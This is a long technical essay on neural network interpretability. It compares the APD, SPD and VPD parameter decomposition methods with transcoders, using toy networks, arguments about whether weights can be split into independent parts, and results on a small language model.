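These counts are only an illustration. Nobody has run APD or SPD on this network, and the counts do not imply that either method would find these splits. They do show that the choice of account depends on the criterion, because splitting by rows needs the fewest pieces if an explanation may omit the interference and the most if it must reproduce it.

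The two pieces that are always in use do not rank first under either standard. When the output has to be exact, they need six uses in total, while splitting by pattern needs four. Four is the minimum because at least two pieces are needed to make up W_out, and each is in use on at least two inputs. A rank-one piece is unused on an input only when its reading weights are perpendicular to that input's activity pattern, and in two dimensions they can be perpendicular to only one of these three patterns.

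However, the lowest count is not a good reason to believe in the split by pattern. We could have built it around inputs 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, with the same count, and nothing about the network makes one of these choices better. The pieces can also be much larger than the matrix and mostly cancel each other. This would happen if the first two patterns were (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), because the reading weights would be about 5.3 and −4.7.

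The counting argument carries over to the trained network if any 50 of its 100 activity patterns are independent. A rank-one piece can then be inactive on at most 49 inputs, so it is in use on at least 51. Since there are at least 50 pieces, an input uses at least 25.5 of them on average. An exact split of W_out could therefore leave at most just under half of its pieces inactive on an average input.

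W_in does not have this problem, because its idle pieces multiply zeros. That may be why APD, SPD and the later method in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* agree about W_in.

The example also shows that APD's comparison formula gives better scores to components that leave out interference. The network's contributions to mapping 1 are (1, 0). Pairing the first column of W_in with the first row of W_out also gives (1, 0), so this component scores perfectly even though it omits all of input 1's effects on outputs 2 and 3. Pairing the same column with the piece for input 1's pattern gives (4/3, −1/3), which differs from the network's contributions even though this component reproduces the network's output on input 1 exactly.

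### How much interference there is

An explanation can safely ignore interference if there is very little of it. The trained network has 50 neurons, and when an input is 1, those neurons supply about 0.6 at the matching output. We can use these two facts to estimate the minimum amount of interference in the network.

A table with 100 rows and 100 columns can record what the layer adds to each output when each input in turn is set to 1. The entries on the diagonal are about 0.6, and all the others are interference. Everything in the table passes through 50 neurons, so its rank is at most 50. In any square matrix of rank r whose diagonal adds up to t, the squares of all the entries add up to at least t²/r. The diagonal here adds up to about 60, so the squares add up to at least about 60²/50 = 72. The diagonal contributes about 100 × 0.6² = 36, so the interference contributes at least about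 another 36.

Measured by squared size, at least half of what the layer writes on these inputs is interference. It is easy to miss because it is spread over 9,900 entries, each typically about 0.06, a tenth of the useful value. This may be why the layer's output looked almost unchanged when Braun and colleagues removed half of the unrelated components. If those components roughly match the rows of the table, each removal changed one output by about 0.06.

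The estimate also helps explain why APD and SPD disagree. APD ranks components one at a time by their effect on the output and keeps the top few. The component for the active input has a far larger effect than any other, so APD can discard the other 99 regardless of their combined effect. SPD weakens many subcomponents at once and measures the total error, so the small effects all contribute to it.

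### The penalty sweep

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD with several values of β₃, the weight of the importance penalty, to see how it affects the result. They repeated the test with a single active input each time.

When the value was too low, a single input activated several subcomponents of W_in, so even the undisputed part of the decomposition failed. An intermediate value gave the published result. When the value was too high, W_out split into roughly one subcomponent per mapping. Many of these also had a small importance for other mappings, the main importances dropped far below 1, and the reconstruction losses were high.

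Bushnaq and colleagues treat the third result as a failure caused by a bad setting. But a simplified calculation suggests that SPD should give this result for a matrix divided by mapping when every piece also carries some interference. Suppose that removing a piece completely would change the output by a squared amount s. If the piece has importance g, random masking causes an average squared error of (1 − g)²s/3. The penalty adds pg², where p is its strength on the same scale. The sum is smallest at

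g = s/(s + 3p)

For an input of 1, s is 0.6² = 0.36 for the matching output's piece and about 0.06² = 0.0036 for each of the other pieces.

| Penalty strength p | Importance of the matching piece | Importance of each other piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

With a weak penalty, nearly all of the 100 pieces stay in use, and keeping W_out as 50 pieces gives a lower total loss. As the penalty grows, the pieces that supply only interference weaken first, leaving one main piece and many weak ones. A strong penalty then weakens the main piece too. The calculation can explain only the general pattern, because it ignores the masks on W_in and the loss that masks one matrix at a time, and because p is not equal to β₃.

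The penalty that makes SPD drop the interference also weakens the useful pieces, so the reported losses combine both errors. The sweep therefore does not show that a per-mapping split must reconstruct the network badly. A fairer test would split W_out by mapping, keep the matching piece at full strength and measure only what is lost elsewhere.

Bushnaq and colleagues' advice on choosing β₃ does not settle the matter either. They recommend that at least some importances equal 1 on most inputs, which rules out the high setting, and that the reconstruction losses be no larger than interference from inactive mechanisms could plausibly cause. A per-mapping split with its main pieces at full strength could meet both recommendations, since it omits only interference. But they describe such interference as small, and in this network it is small at each output but large in total.

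They also describe an ideal case in which any β₃ above zero should make the desired decomposition the best one. It requires training without noise or rounding errors, and inactive mechanisms that have no effect on the output. The per-mapping pieces of W_out don't meet that last condition, so the ideal case doesn't support them, but it doesn't clearly support the whole-layer account either. When the penalty is tiny, an exact match takes priority and the penalty only decides between exact splits. In the three-input example, this favours the split by pattern.

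The group later changed the penalty. In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a toy model with 64 circuits in eight groups. The importance penalty does not favour 64 rank-one matrices, one for each circuit, over eight, one for each group, because both versions use one matrix when only one circuit is active. VPD adds a second penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often each subcomponent is active. If it grew with the square, a matrix that served eight circuits would have a penalty of 64, while eight matrices that served one circuit each would have a total penalty of 8. VPD's penalty also favours splitting, but more weakly. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that this is the best choice. The correction is sensible, but it shows that the number of parts in a decomposition depends partly on what the method's designers decide to penalise.

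### APD's choice of k

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD's result for W_out is due to a badly chosen k, the number of components APD keeps per sample. They do not report rerunning APD with a different k.

The numbers give some support to the idea. Samples have one active input on average, and Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28. If W_out were a single component, APD would need one component of W_in for each active input, plus W_out whenever at least one input was active. With 100 inputs that are each active 1 per cent of the time, that happens in about 63 per cent of samples, so APD would need 1.63 components on average, more than k. Braun and colleagues had in effect assumed that each input needs one component, and the per-mapping result fits that assumption.

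But this may overstate what APD needed. When an input is negative, most neurons are inactive, and removing all the components would barely change the layer's output. If only positive inputs need components, the average is 0.5 for W_in plus 0.39 for the chance that at least one input is positive, a total of 0.89, which is well within the limit of 1.28.

APD's penalty on singular values, which had ten times the weight of the other losses, is another possible explanation. If all 50 singular values of W_out were equal, the penalty for activating the whole matrix would be about 68 times the penalty for activating one of 100 equal rank-one pieces with separate outputs. The penalty would then have strongly favored splitting W_out whatever the value of k. Raising k from 1 to 1.28 did not merge the pieces, since APD used the increase to spread some mappings over several components.

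The choice of k is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. SPD also splits W_out by mapping when the penalty for using more pieces is high enough, and this similarity between the methods is more informative than the choice of k. The published results differ partly because APD's settings favored discarding interference, while the chosen SPD settings did not.

### Functional weights and tolerated noise

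Braun and colleagues deliberately leave out interference from overlapping mechanisms. A transcoder uses a threshold to keep this interference out of the explanation, while APD uses attributions to leave out components that have too little effect on the output. But APD is also meant to match the activity inside the network, which should in theory contain noise from unused components, and Braun and colleagues call finding the right balance an open problem.

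One way to make progress is to ask whether the interference does anything useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), by interpretability researchers at Anthropic, examines this question in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It rewrites the model as about 331 million virtual weights, each of which measures the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. The units are tokens (words or fragments of words), positions in the text, transcoder features, and the model's scores for possible next tokens.

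They measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the training loss rises when they remove it. A harmful weight therefore has negative helpfulness. They define interference weights as irrelevant or harmful connections.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model processes as a series of fragments. After "IN" it should predict "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the predictions, it makes them worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model counteract it. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves "E" up to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

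This is a good argument for filtering, because someone who read the largest weight as part of the model's knowledge would be wrong about what the model had learned, even though the weight is real. Moderate filtering also raises the loss very little. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07 nats.

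The same experiment also shows why filtering is risky. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap to suggest a cutoff between effective and ineffective weights. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. For one feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, mainly French, filtering removed misleading connections to Arabic script but left other harmful weights among the useful ones.

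How many weights an explanation can leave out also depends on the standard it must meet. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. An explanation that kept every such weight in the network would contain more than 150 million, and one that kept only those whose helpfulness was statistically significant would still contain tens of millions. But 2.4 per cent of the sampled weights supplied 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent supplied 99 per cent.

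A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so "harmful" means harmful on average over the training data. Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens of text to estimate these averages. A weight that looked like noise could matter more on unusual text. Someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes should be especially interested in the harmful weights.

Weights that look like noise may also cancel one another. One feature in the model is active on line breaks, mostly in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. The feature receives position information both directly and through attention, and the two signals almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant value. An explanation that kept only one of them would misrepresent when the feature is active.

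The toy network has a similar complication, because some of the layer's interference cancels cross-talk from the direct path. When only input j is active, output i should be zero. Suppose the direct path adds a small amount d there and the layer adds e. The layer's contribution helps if it brings the total closer to zero, which happens when e has the opposite sign to d and is less than twice its size. If d is 0.03, a layer output of −0.04 is helpful and one of −0.08 is harmful. Since the training target is known, researchers could sort all 9,900 off-target effects this way without needing a billion examples.

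Even this would not make the helpful effects separate parts of the network. Turner and colleagues note that each virtual weight is a product of shared matrices, so removing one does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. APD's components do consist of actual weights, so removing them on a given input is a real edit, but the edit has to be different for each input. No fixed set of weights for 50 neurons could produce 0.6 at all 100 matching outputs and zero elsewhere, because the interference would have to be at least as large as before. A per-mapping explanation that leaves out this interference describes the network on one input at a time and hides the downside of sharing neurons.

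Shi and colleagues also point out that intended connections and interference can have similar sizes, so a size threshold cannot separate them. Parameter decomposition is supposed to do better, but they note that nobody has tested how well it separates the two on a network whose interference is known.

On balance, the stronger argument is that an explanation may leave out interference but should measure it. In the language model, removing most of the virtual weights raises the loss only slightly, and keeping them all would make the useful ones hard to find. In the toy network, interference makes up at least half of the layer's squared output on single inputs, so calling the per-mapping pieces a decomposition of W_out is misleading unless their supporters also report the remainder. Turner and colleagues plot the loss against the share of weights they keep. A similar plot for W_out, showing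 the error against the number of pieces used, would put both accounts on the same scale.

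## Can a network's weights be split into parts that work separately?

Counting the parts that an input needs makes sense only if the weights can be split into parts that work separately. APD and SPD both assume that a network's weights are a sum of parts, each of which can carry out its mechanism on its own. Stefan Heimersheim calls this assumption weight linearity, and Braun and colleagues call it parameter linearity.

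Heimersheim considers the assumption crucial and unusual. For example, a transcoder might use 24,576 units to describe a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, and the units' weights would add up to something much larger than the original matrix. He warns against taking the comparison too far, since transcoders also add their own nonlinear functions.

Braun and colleagues say the assumption approximately holds for every network they studied. Two kinds of network satisfy it almost automatically. In the small superposition models, each column of the weight matrix serves one feature and does nothing when that feature is zero. The hand-built network computes four functions of a number x, each combining a sine and a cosine, and adds up the ones its control inputs switch on. Each function has its own ten neurons, so every weight belongs to a single function. Heimersheim finds these examples unsatisfactory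 because he expects mechanisms in realistic networks to share neurons.

### Three features in a plane

His counterexample is a matrix that multiplies everything by 5, in a network that represents three features in two dimensions. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The obvious way to split the weights is into one rank-one piece per feature. Each piece projects the input onto its feature's direction and multiplies the result by five.

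| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Piece for feature 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Piece for feature 2 | 1.25, −2.17 | −2.17, 3.75 |
| Piece for feature 3 | 1.25, 2.17 | 2.17, 3.75 |
| Sum of the pieces | 7.5, 0 | 0, 7.5 |
| The network's matrix | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

The sum is too large because the directions overlap, so feature 1 also activates the other two pieces. Shrinking every piece by a third corrects the sum, but then each feature needs the other features' pieces as well, as in the pentagon example.

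Rank-two pieces come closer. Suppose piece 1 multiplies feature 1's direction by 5 and the perpendicular direction by −5/3, and pieces 2 and 3 do the same for their own features. The three pieces now add up to the right matrix, and each gives the correct output for its own feature.

The pieces still do not work separately. When feature 1 is active, piece 2 writes (0, −2.89) and piece 3 writes (0, 2.89). These cancel, so removing both leaves the output at (5, 0), but removing only piece 3 changes it to (5, −2.89). In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues count two components as necessary if they can be removed only together.

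No split works under that rule, because a piece that outputs zero for features 2 and 3 outputs zero everywhere, as in the two-neuron example. Heimersheim agrees with the APD group that this matrix should count as a single component. He also credits Bushnaq with the description-length argument that the matrix contains only four numbers, while listing a separate component for each of a huge number of features would take far more.

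### A weaker requirement

Heimersheim also credits Bushnaq with the idea of mechanistic faithfulness. This is the property that removing a part of the explanation corresponds to a possible change in the network's own weights. If an explanation lists mechanisms A, B and C, there must be weights θ_AB for a network without C, weights θ_A for a network with neither B nor C, and so on for every other combination. Weight linearity also requires these weights to add up:

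θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

A network could meet only the weaker requirement because of its biases. Suppose mechanisms A, B and C share a neuron, and each can disturb it by up to 0.1 while idle. The network needs a bias of −0.2 to filter out the disturbance from two idle mechanisms. With C removed, a bias of −0.1 is enough, and a mechanism on its own needs none. Every removal corresponds to a definite bias, but θ_AB = −0.1 and θ_C = 0 add up to −0.1, not the −0.2 that the full network needs. Braun and colleagues avoided such cases by leaving biases out of the decomposition and treating them as one component that is always active.

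The matrix in the plane fails even the weaker requirement. Removing only feature 1 would require a matrix that multiplies v₂ and v₃ by 5 and v₁ by zero. But v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), so any matrix that multiplies v₂ and v₃ by 5 also multiplies v₁ by 5.

A transcoder can describe this matrix with three separate units anyway. Each unit computes ReLU(v_i · x) and writes five times the result along v_i. When the input is v₁, the first unit is active, while the other two receive −0.5 and output zero, so the total output is exactly right. Deleting the first unit removes feature 1 and leaves the others intact, which no edit to the matrix could do. The description has three separate mechanisms only because the transcoder has three ReLUs that the matrix lacks.

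*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises the same concern about sparse replacements in general. A transcoder that matches a layer's output may be using a different method, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a case of this in a Boolean toy model whose mechanism is known. Transcoders that span several layers can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits.

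A single unit can match a network's outputs but lose its intermediate step. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and a network computes p = ReLU(a + b − 1) and then ReLU(p + c − 1). Its output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. The single unit ReLU(a + b + c − 2) gives the same outputs. But setting p to zero in the network always makes its output 0, while the single unit does not depend on p.

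The VPD paper uses the term for something close to Braun and colleagues' strict test of inactivity, in which no combination of removals may change the output. Because VPD also requires the components to add up to the network's weights, it effectively requires weight linearity.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that passing this test also lets researchers combine explanations. For example, researchers could explain how a model closes brackets and how it predicts pronouns, then combine the two sets of components and expect the result to preserve both behaviours.

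### Shifted thresholds

Heimersheim's intuition against weight linearity concerns neurons that receive several inputs. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₂ set to −0.5.

| x₁ | Neuron's output | Output after removing x₂'s weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The neuron normally responds only when x₁ is above 0.5, but after the removal it responds whenever x₁ is above zero. Its response to x₁ therefore depends on x₂, so a component for x₁ cannot work independently. Heimersheim thinks a network's weights would have to be quite special for linearity to hold.

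A decomposition can keep both components whenever both inputs matter, so this difficulty arises only when a component counts as unused but still contributes to the neuron's input. That does not happen in the toy network's W_in, because an inactive input is exactly zero.

In deeper networks, idle circuits can send small signals. Suppose 100 of them each shift a neuron's input by 0.02, half upwards and half downwards, so the shifts cancel. Removing a random half typically moves the neuron's threshold by about 0.1, while removing the 50 that push downwards moves it by 1.

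Bushnaq and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that a decomposition need not survive every possible removal. They suggest requiring it to survive the removals that someone might realistically make, such as erasing a model's knowledge of biology. That seems sensible, but it makes weight linearity a matter of degree, which depends on the removals researchers try.

### Circuits that share neurons

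The intuition that weights can be split this way comes from theoretical constructions in which many small circuits share one large network, and the network's weights are designed to be the sum of the circuits' weights. Averaging each circuit's result over several neurons also reduces the error from shifted thresholds. If a circuit has ten neurons that should all output 0.8, and another active circuit shares one of them and lowers its output to 0.3, the average falls only to 0.75. This error is rare if the circuits are rarely active together.

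When Heimersheim raised the question, he knew of no trained network whose weights could be split into parts that work separately. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest why training might produce one. If a layer contains one circuit that looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and another that does arithmetic with months, interactions between them at shared neurons could produce wrong answers, so training should discourage those interactions. This argument is persuasive for unrelated circuits, but related circuits may depend on such interactions.

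A reader of Apollo Research's summary of APD also pointed to task arithmetic, in which researchers add and subtract the weight changes produced by fine-tuning. The APD group agreed that this work suggests some linearity. But task arithmetic deals with changes to a network that already works, which is much less ambitious than splitting all of the network's weights into mechanisms.

### Tests in a language model

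The VPD paper comes closest to testing the assumption on a network that nobody designed to satisfy it, a language model with 67 million parameters. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, and the decomposed version has a loss of 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place. Randomly weakening the subcomponents that VPD rates as unimportant raises the loss to 2.84, and removing them completely raises it to 2.94. If these subcomponents did nothing, neither change should raise the loss. VPD does not train directly on complete removal, which may account for part of the increase when they are removed.

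Bushnaq and colleagues also ran an adversarial search for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant subcomponents. They measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Treating all 50,277 possible tokens as equally likely would give a divergence of at most about 10.8, so the longer searches make the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. Interference noise may explain some of this, but the group's evaluation method makes the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts so that it cannot exploit the noise in a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much better robustness is achievable. The result could therefore reflect an imperfect decomposition,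 a failure of weight linearity, or both, and it does not show which.

The same paper also reports a preliminary, direct measurement of shared neurons. Each pair of subcomponents in an input matrix gets a score, which is the product of two ratios. The first measures how strongly the two connect to the same neurons, and the second measures how strongly they are active at the same time. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1. If two subcomponents have equally strong weights on ten neurons each and share one, the first ratio is 0.1. If they are equally active but are active together 5 per cent of the time, the second is 0.05, and the score is 0.005.

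In the model's first layer, most scores are far below 1. Many of the large ones occur within groups of related subcomponents or involve a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer has noticeably more interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may mean that its decomposition went wrong.

They call the measure crude and note that it does not show how much an interaction affects the output. It also multiplies each subcomponent's activity by its causal importance, so a subcomponent rated unimportant counts as inactive. The measure therefore leaves out the small signals from idle circuits, which are the ones that could shift a threshold after a removal.

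### Consequences for the output matrix

If the output has to stay the same, weight linearity favours the whole-layer account. W_out receives 100 activity patterns in 50 dimensions, much as the matrix in the plane receives three features in two dimensions. Unlike in that example, the 100 output directions are independent in the 1,000-dimensional residual stream, so the per-mapping pieces of W_out can add up exactly, and each gives the right value at its own output. Removing the other pieces removes only interference, so the per-mapping account needs only approximate weight linearity.

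If weight linearity fails in trained networks generally, both methods impose a form that the networks' mechanisms do not have. This is less of a problem for the whole-layer account, since it does not split W_out.

Supporters of the per-mapping account could still appeal to mechanistic faithfulness, but the requirement as Heimersheim states it is easy to meet here. If 50 of the 100 mappings are removed, suitable weights certainly exist, because 50 neurons could each implement one of the remaining mappings perfectly. Those weights would not resemble the trained network's, so the requirement would be informative only if it also limited how far the weights may change.

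The two-layer version of the toy network is a better place to look for shifted thresholds, because interference from the first layer reaches the second layer's neurons. But the half-ablation test on that network cannot show whether thresholds shifted, because many components served two mappings, which could cause the same errors as a shifted threshold.

A later correction also removes some of the support that SPD's resemblance to APD gave for splitting W_out. With a strong importance penalty, SPD had divided the matrix by mapping, much as APD did. But SPD's training allowed masks to fall slightly below zero, which subtracts a piece instead of removing it. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that most of the splitting disappears once masks cannot go negative.

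## What the methods find in larger networks

VPD is the first of the three methods to be applied to a complete language model, so it provides initial evidence on whether the output matrices of a network trained on real text behave like the toy network's W_out.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model themselves on a large public text collection. It has four layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each layer has an MLP with an input matrix, neurons and an output matrix, as in the toy network, but with 3,072 neurons. Each layer also has an attention part, which uses four matrices to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to copy from, the value matrix determines what to copy, and the attention output matrix writes the result to the stream. That makes six matrices per layer and 24 in total. As in the earlier work,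 the group did not decompose the embedding and unembedding.

### What changed from SPD

SPD's random masks can miss damaging combinations of removals, because many small errors tend to cancel when their signs are random. VPD keeps the random masks and adds a second set found by optimisation. The optimiser starts from some combination of removals and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that moves the model's predictions furthest from the original ones. It can remove each subcomponent only as far as the predicted causal importance allows, so if it finds a damaging combination, either an importance was too low or the subcomponents themselves are wrong.

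The second change concerns the sum. SPD's subcomponents only approximately add up to the original matrix. VPD defines a leftover component for each matrix:

Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

With Δ included, the sum is exact by definition, but this would mean little if Δ could contribute to the model's behaviour unnoticed. VPD therefore fixes Δ's causal importance at zero on every input. The optimiser can then remove Δ whenever doing so harms the model's performance, which pushes anything the model needs into the subcomponents. A separate loss keeps Δ small.

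SPD predicted each subcomponent's causal importance with a separate tiny network that took a single number as input. VPD instead uses one transformer, which takes the activity in all of the model's layers as input and predicts every importance together. Including all layers matters because a subcomponent can respond strongly to a token and still be unnecessary if later parts of the model suppress its effect.

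VPD has an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components, whereas SPD left this to the researchers' judgement. It merges subcomponents when doing so shortens the description of which ones the model needs, the same principle that APD used. One resulting component combines three subcomponents from the value matrices of the second and third layers. The model needs all three subcomponents mainly on opening angle brackets.

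The procedure is still rough. Its results depend on a setting, α, that Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully, and it can only group subcomponents that are necessary on the same token. Two parts of one attention mechanism may never meet that condition, because one works on the earlier token and the other on the later one. The researchers rarely used the groups in their analysis, since they found most subcomponents interpretable without them. VPD's results therefore do little to test whether pieces that are always active together form one mechanism, a question that matters for the dispute over W_out.

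### How many subcomponents a token needs

VPD used about a quarter of its 38,912 available subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as used, or "live", if its average causal importance is above one in a million.

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Needed per token, on average | Share of live ones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
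| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

These figures combine all six matrices of a layer, so they give only an upper limit on how many subcomponents the model needs from an output matrix, but the limit is low enough to be useful. In the toy network, W_out had as many subcomponents as its rank, and they were active together. An MLP output matrix in the language model can have a rank of up to 768. If its rank is close to that and the model used all of it on every token, each token would need roughly 768 subcomponents from that matrix alone. No layer needs more than 92 on average from all six matrices together.

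In the second layer's attention, Bushnaq and colleagues report 15 live subcomponents for queries, 48 for keys, 226 for values and 97 for the output. One query and one key subcomponent are in use on almost every token (96.7 and 99.8 per cent of the time), which accounts for about 2 of the 18.9 in use on an average token. That leaves at most 17 of the 97 output subcomponents in use, and the true figure must be lower because some of those 17 are in the value matrix and the MLP.

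The same arithmetic leaves 462 live subcomponents for that layer's two MLP matrices together. If the MLP output matrix has a rank near 768, a large part of it must be unnecessary on all text under this decomposition. That could be a real discovery about the layer or a sign of a bad decomposition. The second layer may not be the best one to generalise from, because it has far fewer live subcomponents than the others and the group found suspiciously many interactions between subcomponents there.

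### Do the output matrices divide?

The ceiling is compatible with a weaker version of the whole-layer account, in which an MLP output matrix has only a few dozen live subcomponents but the model needs all of them on every token. We can rule this out by examining individual subcomponents, but not by counting them.

Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They respond weakly or not at all elsewhere, even to the same characters in ordinary text. A subcomponent in the first layer's MLP output matrix responds to female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts. These parts of the output matrices are necessary on some inputs but not on most others.

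To test whether such a part does what it seems to do, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of the six emoticon subcomponents by hand. They kept its reading direction but replaced its writing direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with limited effects on other text. They also trained small add-on matrices to make the same change, for comparison. With 10 training examples, these beat the manual edit on text near the emoticons but not on text in general. With 947 examples, they beat it on both. The group acknowledges choosing a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents, so the result shows that separable parts exist in an output matrix, but not how common they are.

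*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Antoine Vigouroux with Lee Sharkey of the VPD group, reports a stricter version of this test. Their variant puts everything the chosen inputs do not need into one large leftover component per matrix. For a 12-layer model, they chose the Python inputs "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". They then swapped the writing directions within each of two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in a value matrix and the other in an MLP output matrix. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". Its predictions on most other text barely changed, including where it already predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons.

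A targeted search can make an undivided matrix look divided, though. Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran the search on the small superposition model with an inserted identity matrix. Targeting one feature returned a piece of the identity matrix that carried only that feature, while targeting three returned the whole rank-two matrix. We should therefore expect the search to find separate pieces for numpy and pandas on either account. The better evidence is that exchanging those pieces did so little harm elsewhere. A plain decomposition of the same two prompts also produced rank-one pieces, but removing them did a lot of damage to other text, so a small edit doesn't guarantee small side effects.

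Judging by these results, VPD can divide at least some output matrices, which goes against Bushnaq's earlier expectation that networks would mostly use each one as a single global map.

One reason may be that the toy network has unusually few neurons for its mappings, so almost any positive input sends activity through all of W_out. A language model has more neurons than stream dimensions, and if most of them are nearly inactive on a given token, the matching columns of the output matrix contribute almost nothing. The matrix can then be split for the same reason it could be in a toy network with one neuron per mapping.

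The other reason is how much error VPD allows. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this by how far into the original training run the unmodified model performed equally well. With every subcomponent but without the leftovers, the decomposed model matches the original at 82 per cent of its training. The figure falls to 27 per cent with random masks and 12 per cent with only the needed subcomponents. The model improves slowly late in training, so these low percentages correspond to fairly small increases in loss, but they show that the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents contain much of what the model learned late. The group compares this with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaces far more of its model, but the two models are too different for a fair comparison.

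The evidence therefore counts against extending the whole-layer account to language models at VPD's level of error. It does not show that these output matrices would divide under the stricter standard that kept W_out whole, which required the output to stay almost exactly the same. VPD also has an extra penalty on frequently used subcomponents, which favours division. SPD had no such penalty when it left W_out undivided.

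### Comparisons with transcoders

Most of the evidence that VPD improves on transcoders comes from the group that developed it. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder on the same language model. A unit of a per-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream and contributes to one MLP's output, while a unit of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. The group replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once and measured how much its loss rose for a given number of active parts.

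What counts as one part affects the result. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, whereas a per-layer unit has 768 for reading and 768 for writing, or 1,536. A cross-layer unit in the first layer writes to all four MLP outputs, so it also has 3,840. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measured sparsity in three ways: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD had the smaller rise in loss at the same sparsity on all three measures.

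This comparison favours VPD, as the group acknowledges, because they trained VPD to preserve the model's final predictions and the transcoders to imitate each layer separately. When they gave the methods matching objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. VPD still did better on an objective it was not trained on, while the transcoders tended to overfit to their own. The sparsity advantage therefore probably comes more from the training objective than from splitting weights.

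The result on feature splitting is stronger. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents in their main decomposition. All four runs ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents ("live" is defined slightly differently here than in the table above), and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. Transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units both used nearly all of them. Unlike with transcoders, the number of parts VPD finds is therefore not just a product of how many it has available, though it could still depend on the penalties, which were the same in all four runs.

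To compare interpretability, the group showed a language model several pieces of text on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders that the group had trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. This result depends on discarding causal importances below 0.1, and VPD scored much lower without that cutoff. The cutoff is defensible because it raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But the test measures whether the texts that activate a part resemble one another, and a part can pass even if its weights don't do what the texts suggest.

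An outside comparison is less favourable. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 and three Qwen2.5 models. They wanted to compare circuits only between replacements that preserved the model about equally well, with losses within 0.001 of each other. VPD with its original objective did not reach the required accuracy, so they compared circuits using a version that approximates the matrix's own output.

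Yan and colleagues' test is independent of the VPD group but not neutral, because they have a rival method. They approximate a matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each intermediate unit reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. They report matching the accuracy of the trained methods with less than 1 per cent as much data, and needing fewer active connections to reproduce a task. Counting connections partly favours their method by design, since a VPD subcomponent usually has thousands of nonzero weights and nothing in VPD discourages this. Their method also doesn't require that the unused units can be removed in any combination. The original VPD's failure to preserve a single matrix closely enough is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on how connections are counted.

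### Do two runs find the same parts?

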